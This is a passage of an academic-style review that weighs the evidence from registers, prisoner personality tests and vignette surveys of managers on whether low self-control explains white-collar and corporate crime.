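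Appetite for risk is the hardest of these to distinguish from low self-control, because Gottfredson and Hirschi include a liking for risk among its six elements. But people can like risk and still be careful, like a mountaineer who checks every rope twice. The Swedish write-offs fit low self-control a little better than careful risk-taking, since a bold but careful buyer should make some very good acquisitions as well as bad ones. The Dutch tax violations are also poor evidence of a love of danger, because breaking income tax rules offers little excitement.

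Weak respect for rules is easier to separate from low self-control, at least in principle. *Rule orientation and behavior* (2016) presents a scale measuring how acceptable people find it to break legal rules. A cartel member might score high on patience because he plans ten years ahead, yet score low on respect for rules because he finds it acceptable to break competition law. The American findings fit this explanation best, since legal records predicted fraud while luxury spending did not, and executives with records profited most where governance was weak.

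People can also lose respect for rules as adults, which would be hard to explain with a trait that forms in childhood and changes little. *Do financial misconduct experiences spur white collar crime* (2020) provides some evidence of this from Denmark, where the financial supervisory authority had charged some distressed banks with misconduct but not others. Customers of the charged banks were two to three times more likely to be convicted of white-collar crime than similar customers of the other distressed banks. People with no earlier criminal record accounted for the increase, and money did not appear to be the motive.

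A bank's misconduct cannot have changed how its customers' parents raised them. Financial losses are not an obvious explanation either, because the banks in both groups were in trouble. Perhaps customers who saw a bank cheat came to think of cheating as normal. Gottfredson and Hirschi could reply that self-control still determined which customers went on to offend, but they would probably have expected more of the increase to come from people who already had a criminal record. The customers were not executives, though, and even a threefold increase in a rare crime involves few people.

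The Danish and Finnish results make it unlikely that low self-control alone explains why some people commit white-collar crime and others don't. The Dutch result is compatible with them, because people who learn that rules are optional may break traffic rules as well as accounting rules. The same-category pattern in Finnish families suggests that the lesson is often narrower, applying to tax law, for example, but not to assault.

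A direct test would measure both self-control and respect for rules in offenders and in honest colleagues with similar jobs. If the offenders still had less self-control than colleagues with equally little respect for rules, the general theory of crime would have much better support. Registers can't be used for this test because they record what people did but not why.

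## Personality tests of imprisoned managers

Questionnaires can measure traits that researchers can only infer from registers, so psychologists have tested people serving prison sentences for fraud and similar crimes. How to interpret the results depends on the comparison group. Comparing these prisoners with employed managers roughly compares people in the same position, which tests the milder form of the theory's prediction. Comparing them with burglars and drug dealers tests the strict form, in which white-collar offenders are like other criminals.

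It also matters which trait a questionnaire measures. *(Re)considering personality in criminological research* (Thielmann, 2023) reviewed studies of personality and crime and reduced their findings to three characteristics: low morality, short-sightedness and negative affectivity, which is roughly a tendency towards anger and other unpleasant emotions. The general theory of crime is mainly about short-sightedness, but its six elements of low self-control also include self-centredness, which is closer to low morality, and a quick temper, which belongs with negative affectivity. A questionnaire that adds up all six could therefore give a patient but callous executive a worse score for self-control than one that measured only short-sightedness.

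### Integrity tests in American prisons

In *Personality, Integrity, and White-Collar Crime* (1993), the American psychologists Collins and Schmidt compared white-collar prisoners with employees in positions of authority. Collins had described the research earlier in a doctoral thesis, *White collar criminality* (1991), which used five questionnaires and covered 365 prisoners and 344 employees. The prisoners appeared less responsible and reliable than the employees, and more willing to take risks and disregard rules.

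An integrity test separated the two groups best. Employers use these tests to screen job applicants for dishonesty. Collins and Schmidt used a kind that resembles an ordinary personality questionnaire. They called the common theme of their results "social conscientiousness".

The sample was large and irresponsible risk-taking is close to what Gottfredson and Hirschi mean by low self-control, but this evidence for their theory is limited because an integrity test measures a mixture of traits. People who do badly on one tend to steal from their employers, miss work, drink too much and get into fights. *Personality variables related to integrity test scores*, a study of 180 college students, found that conscientiousness was the best single predictor of the scores, although many other traits were related to them too. A prisoner could do badly because he is careless, dishonest or both. Gottfredson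 and Hirschi would see no need to separate these explanations, since they attribute all this behaviour to one trait, but the tests should help to establish whether it is one trait.

The choice of prisoners also limits the result. Collins and Schmidt included a wide range of convictions, not only those of senior people, and left out anyone who had offended on behalf of a company, which excluded price-fixers. Some of their prisoners may therefore have been more like the Yale study's loan cheats than like managers. If so, part of the gap could reflect the difference between people who rise to positions of authority and people who don't, whether or not they break the law.

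### German managers in prison and at work

Blickle, Schlegel and colleagues (2006), in *Some Personality Correlates of Business White-Collar Crime*, tested people much more like the executives who interested Sutherland. The authorities in four German states helped them find 303 prisoners who had held high-level positions in business and had committed non-violent crimes of deception for financial gain. Of these, 111 returned the questionnaire. The researchers dropped 35 because their reported convictions did not fit this definition. The remaining 76 had caused average losses of about $1.9 million through crimes such as embezzlement, bribery, tax evasion and fraudulent bankruptcy. For comparison, the researchers wrote to 400 working managers and received 150 replies.

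The study measured four traits. Hedonism means placing a high value on pleasure. Narcissism combines grandiosity, a need for admiration and a lack of empathy. Conscientiousness means being orderly, dutiful and self-disciplined, and thinking before acting. The researchers took the fourth trait, which they called behavioural self-control, from Gottfredson and Hirschi's theory.

The table gives the simple correlation between each trait and being a prisoner or a manager. In a sample of this size, a correlation has to exceed .13 to be statistically significant. The last column shows how much adding the trait improved the fit of a model that already included gender and a scale for detecting self-flattering answers. Fit can range from 0 to 1.

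| Trait | Who scored higher | Simple correlation | Improvement in fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Prisoners | .21 | .08 |
| Narcissism | Prisoners | .20 | .02 |
| Conscientiousness | Prisoners | .17 | .03 |
| Behavioural self-control | Managers | .11 | .05 |

Blickle and colleagues concluded that low self-control predicts white-collar crime, as the theory predicts, but their result was significant only after they adjusted for gender and self-flattery. The unadjusted correlation amounts to a gap of only about a third of a point on a scale from 4 to 12.

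The result for conscientiousness is more surprising, and it did not need any adjustment. Collins and Schmidt's work had led the researchers to expect careless offenders, but the prisoners rated themselves as more conscientious than the managers rated themselves. People with low self-control give up on difficult tasks and don't think ahead, so they should score low on conscientiousness. The German offenders therefore appeared to have more self-control than the managers, which is the opposite of what the general theory of crime predicts.

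Blickle and colleagues suggest that high-ranking offenders combine high conscientiousness with low integrity. They think a conscientious manager becomes very good at the technical side of his job, believes he will not get caught and is therefore more willing to break the law. This would make him much like the patient manager who commits fraud when the chance of detection is 5 per cent. But they did not ask the prisoners how likely they had thought they were to get caught. They did not measure integrity either, because no German integrity test was available. The claim about low integrity comes instead from Collins and Schmidt's study of American prisoners, who were a very different group.

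It is also unclear how Collins and Schmidt's prisoners could have done so badly on an integrity test if white-collar offenders are unusually conscientious. Blickle and colleagues answer that Collins and Schmidt did not measure conscientiousness, despite the name they gave their result. That is true, but the study of college students suggests that integrity scores depend heavily on conscientiousness. A better explanation may be that the two groups of offenders differed. A man who ran a company for ten years before stealing from it probably had to be more conscientious than someone who lied on a loan application. The German definition also included crimes committed on behalf of a company, some of which require patience. Blickle and colleagues could not check whether these offenders were the conscientious ones, because they could not separate them from people who stole from their employers.

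It is also unclear how similar the prisoners' jobs were to the managers', because the researchers did not ask about job titles or education, to protect the prisoners' anonymity. The prisoners had earned about $66,000 in the year before prison, compared with $105,000 for the managers. Part of the difference may come from the investigations, which can ruin a business long before the trial, but some prisoners may have held less senior posts.

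### Using cheating to measure self-control

Blickle and colleagues had no German scale of behavioural self-control, so they wrote four short scenarios in which a person has a chance to cheat someone. Respondents chose to cheat, not to cheat or to do something in between. The researchers counted cheating as low self-control and honesty as high.

This assumes what the study was supposed to test. A respondent who hasn't thought about the consequences gets the same score as one who thinks the risk is worth taking or sees nothing wrong with cheating. In Thielmann's terms, the scenarios probably measure low morality at least as much as short-sightedness.

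The researchers did check their scale against a better one, a questionnaire by the psychologist Bernd Marcus that they obtained while the study was under way. It covers past conduct that could have bad long-term consequences, such as trouble at school, drug use, fights, wasted money and traffic offences. These are very close to the theory's analogous acts. The researchers gave both scales to another 171 managers and found a statistically significant correlation of .20. They took this as support for the scenarios, though they admitted that the correlation was not very high.

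A correlation of .20 means that the two measures share about 4 per cent of their variation. If 171 people took two arithmetic tests and the results agreed this poorly, nobody would think that both tests measured arithmetic. Some of the disagreement must be due to chance, because a test with only four scenarios is imprecise, but that imprecision is not a reason to trust the test. Only the extra managers answered the questionnaire about past conduct, so the study cannot show whether the prisoners had lived more recklessly than the managers.

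Research on actual cheating gives another reason for doubt. In *Filling in the missing pieces*, Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024) gave 1,916 people two chances, about five weeks apart, to earn money by being dishonest. Whether they cheated was related to callous and manipulative traits and to low honesty-humility (insincerity, greed and a sense of entitlement), but not to self-control. If people with little self-control cheat no more than others, a willingness to cheat is a poor sign of low self-control.

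Gottfredson and Hirschi could object that experiments of this kind normally carry no punishment. With no later consequences to neglect, a patient person and an impulsive one would both take the money. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but the same objection applies to the scenarios, because a respondent who ticks "cheat" on a questionnaire doesn't risk punishment either.

Hedonism is not clear evidence of low self-control, because a manager can value good food and holidays very highly and still save for them. The prisoners had also served almost two years on average when they answered, and people in prison may well attach more importance to enjoying life than people outside do.

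### Correcting for flattering answers

The self-control result depended on adjusting for social desirability, so it matters whether that adjustment was sound. Blickle and colleagues used a scale that asks people whether they behave improbably well. Researchers usually take high scores as a sign that someone is giving answers that make them look good.

The two groups differed far more on this scale (.52) than on any of the four traits. Blickle and colleagues report that their full model explained 69 per cent of the variation between prisoners and managers, but gender and social desirability explained 44 per cent before any of the traits were added.

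The article contradicts itself about which group gave the more flattering answers. The discussion says it was the prisoners. But the prisoners scored higher, and the description of the method says that higher scores mean less flattery. If that description is correct, it was the managers who presented themselves too favourably.

People with higher scores on the scale also tended to choose the honest option in the scenarios. Adjusting for the scale therefore makes the prisoners' honesty look less impressive. It also doubles the link between self-control and group membership, from .11 to about .22, according to a rough calculation from the published correlations. The adjustment is reasonable if high scorers were exaggerating their virtues, but much harder to justify if they were being candid or really were better behaved.

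The evidence that high scores on such scales identify dishonest people is poor. *Dishonest responding or true virtue* tested a similar scale against people's behaviour and found that low scorers cheated more, which suggests that some high scorers are honest. Hilbig and colleagues found no relation between such scales and cheating in their larger sample. The German finding on self-control relies on a doubtful measure and a doubtful correction, so it adds very little support to the theory.

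### Spanish offenders and businesspeople

A much larger study did not replicate most of the German results. In *Delincuencia económica* (2023), Giménez-Salinas Framis, Gómez Lanz and colleagues, working for the Spanish prison service, tested 350 people convicted of economic crimes, 332 convicted of common crimes and 82 businesspeople without convictions. Most of the economic offenders had committed fraud or forgery, and the rest had committed crimes such as tax evasion, bribery or money laundering.

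The table gives average scores for five traits. Moral disengagement is the habit of making excuses for wrongdoing to avoid feeling guilty, for example by telling oneself that everyone does it. Psychopathy here is a matter of degree and combines callousness with impulsiveness.

| Trait | Businesspeople | Economic offenders | Common offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 31.2 | 32.4 | 29.9 |
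| Psychopathy | 15.2 | 17.4 | 19.8 |
| Moral disengagement | 12.7 | 16.1 | 19.8 |
| Narcissism | 26.2 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| Hedonism | 12.7 | 11.8 | 13.5 |

The economic offenders were less narcissistic and less hedonistic than the businesspeople, the opposite of the German result. The two groups did not differ significantly in conscientiousness, but the economic offenders scored higher than the common offenders. So the Spanish study does not confirm that white-collar offenders are more conscientious than honest managers, nor does it suggest that they are less conscientious.

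Economic offenders scored between businesspeople and common offenders on psychopathy and moral disengagement, and all the differences were significant. The milder form of the theory predicts this order for self-control. But moral disengagement is much closer to low morality than to short-sightedness, and psychopathy includes both, so it can't show which matters. Conscientiousness is the best measure of short-sightedness in this table, and it does not follow the predicted order.

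The Spanish study is weaker than the German one as a comparison of people in the same position, because only 39 per cent of its economic offenders had been directors or managers in their last job. The researchers recruited the businesspeople through LinkedIn, Twitter and their university's contacts. Half of the businesspeople had postgraduate degrees, and they filled in an anonymous form online, while the prisoners answered in prison. The study had no social desirability scale, and Giménez-Salinas Framis and colleagues suspect that a wish to look good explains some of the offenders' unexpectedly mild scores. If offenders played down their taste for pleasure, they may also have played down the excuses they make for themselves, and the real gap in moral disengagement would then be larger than the table shows.

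In the questionnaire, 30.5 per cent of the economic offenders reported a penalty from the tax authorities, compared with 7.4 per cent of the businesspeople, though some of the offenders' penalties may have been for the crime that put them in prison. The offenders were slightly less likely to report a traffic fine, at 78.5 per cent compared with 85 per cent. In the Dutch registers, by contrast, white-collar offenders had more traffic violations than their controls, and the registers are better evidence because they don't rely on memory or candour.

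### White-collar prisoners and other prisoners

White-collar prisoners are a mixed group, so an average for all of them can mislead. Walters and Geyer (2004), in *Criminal Thinking and Identity in Male White-Collar Offenders*, studied an American minimum-security prison camp where 86 of the 327 men were serving time for white-collar crimes. They divided the white-collar offenders into men arrested only for white-collar crimes and men also arrested for other crimes, then compared the two groups with each other and with men imprisoned for other crimes.

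Ragatz, Fremouw and Baker (2012), in *The psychological profile of white collar offenders*, used the same division in another federal prison sample and also looked at psychopathic traits and mental illness. Their sample had 39 prisoners who had committed only white-collar crimes, 88 white-collar prisoners who had previously committed other crimes too, and 86 prisoners with no white-collar crimes. More than two-thirds of the white-collar prisoners were therefore versatile, as the theory predicts. But judges tend to imprison people with longer records, so a prison is a likely place to find versatile offenders. In the Spanish study, also done in prisons, only 29 per cent of the economic offenders reported an earlier conviction, and for 65 per cent of those offenders it was for another economic crime.

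A mixture like this can hide a real difference. Suppose the 88 versatile offenders have the same average self-control as other prisoners, while the 39 specialists average 0.8 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and for IQ it is 15 points.) The average for all 127 is then only about a quarter of a standard deviation above that of other prisoners, which is equivalent to less than four points on an IQ test.

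*White-collar offenders vs. common offenders* (Ribeiro, Guedes and Cruz, 2019) seems to be the study that best supports the theory. The researchers gave a self-control questionnaire to 74 white-collar prisoners and 63 common offenders in Portugal. The white-collar prisoners were older and better qualified, but the two groups did not differ significantly in self-control. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the general theory of crime was right.

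The Portuguese study was small, so it could easily have missed a real difference and failed to contradict a theory that predicts none. If the true gap were a quarter of a standard deviation, a study of this size would miss it about seven times in ten. To detect it four times in five, the study would have needed around 250 people in each group. Even if the two Portuguese averages had been identical, the true gap could plausibly have been as large as a third of a standard deviation in either direction.

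The Portuguese result makes a very large gap unlikely. If nearly all white-collar prisoners had as much self-control as the price-fixers in the Yale files appeared to have, a sample of 137 people would probably have shown it. But the result supports only the strict form of the theory, which Benson and Moore's court files had already contradicted in a much larger sample. The Portuguese study included no honest managers, so it could not test the milder form.

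The Spanish groups were large enough to reveal smaller differences. In *Profiles of the Dark Triad in Economic vs. Ordinary Offenders*, Halty, Visedo and colleagues (2026) analysed the same 350 economic and 332 common offenders more closely. The economic offenders were less psychopathic, less narcissistic, less manipulative and less morally disengaged. They also had more of what the researchers call soft power, the feeling that others listen to them and take their views into account.

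All these differences were modest. Offender type (economic or common) accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in moral disengagement and less than 2 per cent in each of the other traits. A randomly chosen common offender would have a higher psychopathy score than a randomly chosen economic offender about 62 times in 100. The two groups' scores overlap far too much to tell from a test which kind of crime a prisoner has committed.

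Halty and colleagues warn that their questionnaire may miss a more controlled kind of psychopath, who is charming and manipulative but not impulsive. Such people may exist, but low scores on the questionnaire cannot be evidence for them. Economic offenders would have to score higher than other people on a test designed to detect controlled psychopathy.

Behaviour in prison is more informative about self-control than these scales. Giménez-Salinas Framis and colleagues found that 4.1 per cent of the economic offenders admitted using drugs in prison, compared with 29.1 per cent of the common offenders, who had also received more than three times as many disciplinary sanctions on average. Both groups lived under similar rules, so differences in opportunity affect this comparison less than they would outside prison. The theory treats drug use as analogous to crime, so the difference in drug use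 is strong evidence against the claim that the two kinds of offender are alike. The comparison is not quite fair, because the common offenders were eight years younger on average and many were in prison for drug offences.

### Who answers, and when

The German prisoners' high conscientiousness could be due entirely to who answered the questionnaire. Nearly two-thirds of the German prisoners and managers did not return it, and conscientious people are probably more likely to complete a long form. If half of the 303 prisoners were careful and half careless, and 50 per cent of the careful ones replied but only 24 per cent of the careless ones, the researchers would have received about 111 replies, the number they actually got, and two-thirds would have come from careful people. Among managers the bias could run the other way, if the most diligent were too busy to reply.

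Prisoners may also compare themselves with the people around them. A former finance director who keeps his cell tidy and never misses an appointment might rate himself as very orderly because many of the other inmates are not. The managers outside prison presumably compared themselves with other managers.

All these prisoners took the tests after they were convicted. Prison can change how people think about risk, and a man who has lost his career and his house may give much more weight to distant consequences than he did when he committed his crime. Or he may become bitter and care less about rules. The German researchers acknowledge this problem and advise employers not to use their results to select staff.

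The prisoners also had reasons to make a good impression. In Germany, a prisoner can apply for release after serving two-thirds of the sentence. The prisoners in Blickle and colleagues' study had sentences of almost four years on average and had served nearly two, so a typical respondent was about nine months away from possible release. The researchers promised anonymity, but the prison authorities had helped with the invitation, and some prisoners may not have believed the promise.

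Careless offenders should be overrepresented in prison, which would bias these studies in favor of Gottfredson and Hirschi's theory. Yet neither the German nor the Spanish prisoners scored lower than honest businesspeople on conscientiousness, and the bias makes this result a bigger problem for the theory. Collins and Schmidt's prisoners did seem irresponsible, but they were the group least likely to have been senior managers.

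Research outside prison avoids some of these problems. Bader, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Personality and Actual Criminal Convictions*, linked the personality scores of 12,496 Danish adults to their convictions over the previous 41 years. People low in either honesty-humility or conscientiousness were more likely to have a conviction, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as age, sex, education and income. The pattern varied only slightly between types of offence. This supports Thielmann's view that low morality and short-sightedness each contribute to crime, and suggests that Gottfredson and Hirschi are right about one important cause.

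However, a general sample of Danes contains few executives with fraud convictions, and the convictions came before the personality tests here too.

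## Surveys that ask managers whether they would break the law

Researchers can ask working managers whether they would commit a particular crime, instead of testing prisoners. Criminologists usually do this with a vignette survey, in which respondents read short scenarios with randomly varied details and say how likely they would be to act as described. Respondents hold similar jobs or are training for them, so a survey that also measures self-control comes close to comparing people with different levels of self-control in the same position.

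### How a vignette survey works

*Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing* (Smith, Simpson and Huang, 2007) uses scenarios about Lee, a manager at an imaginary company called Steelcorp. In one, a supervisor orders Lee to release emissions that break US Environmental Protection Agency standards. Steelcorp's sales are falling, and its industry is losing ground to foreign competitors. The release would save the company a lot of money and might bring Lee a promotion and a bonus, but Steelcorp has a code of ethics and recently fired an employee for doing something similar. Lee releases the emissions. Respondents then rate the chance that they would do the same, from 0 (no chance) to 10 (certain).

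The table lists some of the details of Lee's situation that varied between scenarios, including the compliance programme, which is a company's own system for preventing and detecting crime.

| Detail | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A supervisor orders Lee to act | Lee makes the decision |
| Gain to the company | Saves a large amount | Saves a small amount |
| Gain to Lee | A promotion and a bonus | More admiration from co-workers |
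| State of the business | Falling sales in a declining industry | Growing sales in a healthy industry |
| Compliance programme | An anonymous hotline | Audits at random intervals |
| Last employee caught | Fired | No action taken |

Researchers randomly assign the details each respondent reads, which is the main strength of the method. In a real company, a boss who orders crimes may also hire reckless people, and it would be hard to tell whether the orders or the hiring led to an offence. In a vignette survey, the managers who read about an order should be much like those who didn't, so a clear difference between their answers is probably due to the order. Researchers can't assign low self-control, so they can only measure it and check whether people with less self-control are more willing to offend.

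When surveys ask managers how likely they would be to break the law, most answers are close to zero. Smith and colleagues gave 78 managers three scenarios each, about price-fixing, bribery and illegal emissions, and the average answer was 1.57 out of 10. Still, 60 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that they would fix prices. The figure was 47 per cent for illegal emissions and 42 per cent for bribery.

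Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, collected 237 answers from 161 people in business. Respondents seem to find it easier to imagine ignoring an order from an environmental agency than releasing a toxic substance into a local waterway. They answered "no chance at all" 57.5 per cent of the time when the scenario was about the order and 82 per cent of the time when it was about the release.

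### Orders, profits and conscience

In *Low Self-Control, Organizational Theory, and Corporate Crime*, Simpson and Piquero used this method to test the general theory of crime against a rival theory, which holds that a company's pressures and culture lead its managers to commit crimes on its behalf. They surveyed corporate managers and managers in training, and measured low self-control by behaviour rather than attitudes, which avoids Hirschi's objection to personality questionnaires.

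If Gottfredson and Hirschi are right, managers willing to commit a corporate crime should also take more risks elsewhere in their lives, and senior managers should have more self-control than junior ones because promotion selects for it. Simpson and Piquero found no support for the theory's main claims, and the indicators of low self-control were unrelated to the managers' willingness to offend.

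The company's circumstances did matter. Managers were more willing to offend when a supervisor ordered it or when the crime would bring in money or help the company against its competitors. They were less willing when the company had a working compliance programme or when they thought the act was highly immoral. These surveys provide some of the most direct evidence against the theory's account of corporate crime, because they compare managers with other managers and measure self-control separately from the offence.

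An order from a superior had a fairly small effect in the later surveys. Smith and colleagues' correlations imply an average answer of about 2.0 out of 10 when the scenario included an order and 1.2 when it didn't. In the environmental survey, managers admitted some chance of offending in about 36 per cent of answers to scenarios with a supervisor's request and 23 per cent of the others, assuming that half of the scenarios included a request. Simpson and colleagues found that this difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for other influences. But refusing a hypothetical supervisor is easier than refusing one who decides your bonus, so real orders may well have a larger effect.

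The managers' own opinions were much more closely related to their answers. Among Smith and colleagues' respondents, willingness to offend correlated at .51 with the belief that the act would help one's career, at about −.5 with the belief that it was unfair or morally wrong, and at only −.23 with the threat of arrest. However, these opinions were not randomly assigned like details of the scenario, and a manager who is already inclined to fix prices may persuade himself that it is fair and that his bosses will be grateful.

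Smith and colleagues found that the threat of legal punishment worked mostly indirectly. Managers who thought punishment was likely and severe were less willing to offend, but mainly because they also thought the act was wrong and expected to lose their jobs or other people's respect. When the researchers held those opinions constant, managers who feared the law more were slightly more willing to offend. This result is hard to believe, and may have arisen because the measures overlapped too much for the statistical model to separate their effects. In their environmental survey, however, Simpson and colleagues found that credible legal penalties were among the most effective deterrents.

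On average, Smith and colleagues' respondents put the chance of being arrested at about 39 per cent. At that risk, even the impulsive manager from the earlier example would turn down the fraud. If the real chance of arrest is much lower, some of these managers may be refusing crimes that would profit them financially.

Others may not calculate at all. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier survey by Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson, in which threats of punishment mattered mainly to people who did not think the crime was very wrong. People with strong moral objections were unwilling to offend whatever the penalty. This supports Geis's argument that people obey some laws without having to resist temptation.

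The evidence on compliance programmes is less consistent than Simpson and Piquero's result suggests. In simple comparisons from the environmental survey, hotlines and random audits made no clear difference. Respondents were less willing to offend if they read that the company had reprimanded someone for a similar act, but slightly more willing if the company had compulsory ethics training. One such correlation does not show that ethics training causes crime.

 

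With so many details to test, some results will be significant by chance alone. Simpson and colleagues ran 145 statistical tests in their main analysis and would have expected about seven such results. Punishing people who break the rules may matter more than having a programme on paper.

Research on real companies also suggests looking beyond individual managers. *The Criminology of Regulation* (Simpson and van Rooij, 2026) introduces a collection of recent research, most of which studies organisations rather than their managers' personalities. One contribution reviews 33 long-term studies and finds that a small number of offenders seem to account for a disproportionate share of detected violations. If a few companies keep offending while their managers come and go, something about the companies is probably part of the cause, although they may also keep hiring and promoting the same sort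 of person.

### The desire for control

Low self-control may be the wrong trait to look for in managers. In 2005 Nicole Leeper Piquero and two colleagues proposed a different one, the desire for control, meaning the wish to be in charge of events and other people. They expected managers with a strong desire for control to pay close attention to the risk of punishment and care little about the thrill of a crime. These managers might still offend to make their business more predictable. For example, members of a cartel no longer have to guess what their competitors will charge.

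The researchers gave scenarios about price-fixing, bribery and an environmental offence to 13 executives and 33 students, all of them on MBA courses. People with a stronger desire for control were more willing to offend. But the sample was small and mostly students. With 46 people, a correlation has to exceed about .29 to be statistically significant, so the study could detect only fairly strong relationships.

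Piquero, Schoepfer and Langton (2010), in *Completely Out of Control or the Desire to Be in Complete Control?*, examined how low self-control and the desire for control relate to corporate offending. Schoepfer, Piquero and Langton (2013), in *Low self-control versus the desire-for-control*, extended the comparison to other kinds of crime. They report that the desire for control predicted corporate and occupational crime better than low self-control did, but that this was not true of conventional crime.

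Low self-control may still have some effect on business crime, even though it is the weaker of the two predictors. *Extending Social Bond Theory to Occupational Crimes*, an undergraduate thesis by Chen (2021), cites the 2013 study as evidence that low self-control predicts corporate crime.

Craig and Piquero (2016) reached a different result in *The Effects of Low Self-Control and Desire-for-Control on White-Collar Offending*, when they asked about embezzlement, credit card fraud and shoplifting. People with low self-control were more willing to commit these offences, as the general theory of crime predicts. The desire for control made people less willing only if they also had high self-control.

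The choice of offences could explain part of the disagreement. Fixing prices gives a manager more control over the market, while shoplifting gives the thief no control and risks an arrest that would take control away. Someone who likes to be in charge might therefore join a cartel but never steal from a shop. This explanation works less well for embezzlement because it is an occupational crime, and the earlier study had found the desire for control to be the better predictor of such crimes.

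Research on actual fraud also suggests that low self-control matters for offences that do not require a senior job. In *Low self-control and fraud offending*, Holtfreter, Beaver and colleagues (2010) followed a national sample of young adults and found that those with less self-control were more likely to commit credit card and cheque fraud. Reed and Yeager had complained that Hirschi and Gottfredson tested their theory on similar frauds.

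Having control may matter as well as wanting it. In *Control Balance and Exploitative Corporate Crime*, Piquero and Piquero (2006) compared the control that people exercise at work with the control that others exercise over them. A surplus of control, which meant having a lot of say over decisions and procedures, was linked to sales fraud, but a deficit was not. Power may make people feel entitled to exploit customers, but it also gives them more opportunity, because a manager who writes the procedures has fewer people checking whether he follows them.

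Nicole Leeper Piquero co-wrote all of these studies of the desire for control except the one on young adults. A large test by researchers who have not worked with her would be useful, especially since her replication with Craig contradicted the earlier results. The desire for control is a plausible but not well-established explanation of some corporate crime.

### Reputation and loyalty to the company

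The results look better for Hirschi's 2004 definition of self-control, which emphasizes other people's opinions. Smith and colleagues asked managers to suppose that what they had done became known but the authorities took no action. The managers then rated how likely various consequences were and how much of a problem each would be.

Managers who expected worse consequences were less willing to offend. Willingness to offend had a correlation of −.42 with expected damage to future job prospects, −.38 with losing the respect of close friends, −.32 with losing that of business associates and −.22 with losing that of relatives. Hirschi would expect all four correlations to be negative. In the environmental survey, the correlation was −.39 between willingness to offend and a combined measure of harm to the respondent's job and standing in business.

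However, these questions measure how managers judge a cost after a researcher has mentioned it. The neglectful manager in the earlier example understood disgrace but didn't think of it. Smith and colleagues asked about willingness to offend before they listed the consequences. But each manager read three scenarios and answered the same questions after each, so everybody had seen the list by the second scenario.

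The answers also concern particular crimes, while self-control is supposed to be a lasting trait. To find out whether the answers reflect a trait, researchers could check whether the managers who expect few bad consequences from price-fixing also expect few from bribery, pollution and driving home drunk. The strong link with career benefits is another difficulty, because the theory explains crime by differences in restraint and these managers differed in how much they thought they would gain.

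In a survey published in 1988, Lasley asked 435 executives of a multinational car company about offences they had already committed. The survey tested Hirschi's original theory of social bonds. Lasley measured four bonds: attachment to managers, co-workers and the company; commitment to the company; involvement in its activities; and belief in its rules. Chen reports that executives with stronger bonds of each kind committed white-collar crimes less often.

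Lasley's executives evidently differed in their bonds, and the differences were related to their behaviour. This partly answers the worry that nearly all executives would score well on Hirschi's later measure. Chen also cites research by Joost van Onna and Adriaan Denkers on 634 people convicted of white-collar crimes, which found that weak bonds to conventional society can be a strong risk factor.

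Lasley's evidence has several weaknesses. The car company conducted the survey, and an executive who wanted to impress his employer could have exaggerated his loyalty and hidden his offences. That alone would make loyal executives look more honest. Chen points out that the sample was not random. Offending may also have come first, since someone who has been falsifying his expenses for years may stop feeling much attachment to his colleagues.

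The survey used a single question to measure how often the executives had offended, so it can't separate crimes against the company from crimes on its behalf. The difference matters because a loyal executive is less likely to steal from the company but may be more willing to fix prices for it.

### How the theory's defenders could reply

Gottfredson and Hirschi's defenders could object that people don't always act as they say they would. A manager sitting at a desk and reading about Lee, with no money at stake, has time to think of the consequences. An impulsive person may sincerely expect to refuse a bribe and then take it when it is offered. If so, a vignette survey leaves out the conditions in which low self-control leads to crime.

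This is a serious objection, but in Craig and Piquero's study, low self-control predicted people's answers about shoplifting, credit card fraud and embezzlement. The trait can therefore affect what people say they would do, even without real temptation. Answering a survey calmly is also more like deciding to fix prices than like stealing from an unguarded till, because executives who fix prices usually have time to think about it.

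Intentions also have some connection with behaviour. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by the criminologist Greg Pogarsky, in which people's stated willingness to offend corresponded closely to whether they cheated. Simpson and colleagues are more cautious and note that critics think the connection may depend on the respondent's sex and the situation. Cheating in an experiment is also very different from running a cartel for eight years.

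Managers may also answer dishonestly. Someone who plans far enough ahead to conceal a fraud can see the advantage of ticking "no chance at all", even on an anonymous form, while impulsive offenders may be more careless about what they admit. This difference would make low self-control look more closely related to crime than it is, so it can't explain why Simpson and Piquero found no relationship. But it could hide many of the patient offenders who most interest the theory's critics.

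Companies and managers with something to hide can also decline to take part. Simpson and colleagues approached 48 companies for the first part of their survey. Three agreed, but one later withdrew. In the second part, only about 12 per cent of the people who could have received an invitation logged in.

Critics can fairly object that some of this research, particularly the 2005 study, used students. The objection applies less to Smith and colleagues, whose respondents averaged 12 years' business experience even though many were taking MBA courses. Respondents to the environmental survey were on average about 50 years old, with 27 years in business. That survey didn't fully measure self-control, but it included a question about how thrilling the offence would be, and a liking for risk is one of the six elements of low self-control. Each extra point on the 11-point thrill scale multiplied the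 odds of being willing to offend by about 1.5. This gives the theory a little support, although 197 of the 237 answers were zero.

Low self-control might also work through people's attitudes. In a master's thesis, *Self-Control, Attitudinal Beliefs, and White-Collar Crime Intentions*, Lugo (2013) found that attitudes towards environmental offences accounted for at least part of the link between self-control and willingness to commit them. If low self-control makes people more relaxed about pollution, controlling for their moral views in a statistical model will understate its total effect. Lugo also found that attitudes made a significant difference to willingness only among people with average or high self-control, perhaps because people with very little self-control don't consider their principles before acting.

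The best reply is that managers may differ too little in self-control for a survey to detect its effect. Suppose the correlation between low self-control and willingness to offend is .25 in the general population, but managers vary only half as much in self-control as other people. The correlation among managers would then be about .13. A survey of 100 managers would fail to detect it about three times in four, and researchers would need nearly 500 managers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

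This reply is hard to combine with the complaint about students, because students have not yet spent decades competing for promotion and so should vary more in self-control than senior executives do. Even if the reply is correct, a correlation of .13 would mean that self-control accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in managers' willingness to offend, compared with about 26 per cent for the career benefits they expect. Gottfredson and Hirschi could then be right that low self-control makes corporate crime more likely, but their theory would explain very little about which managers commit it.

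## How corporate offences are planned and how they grow

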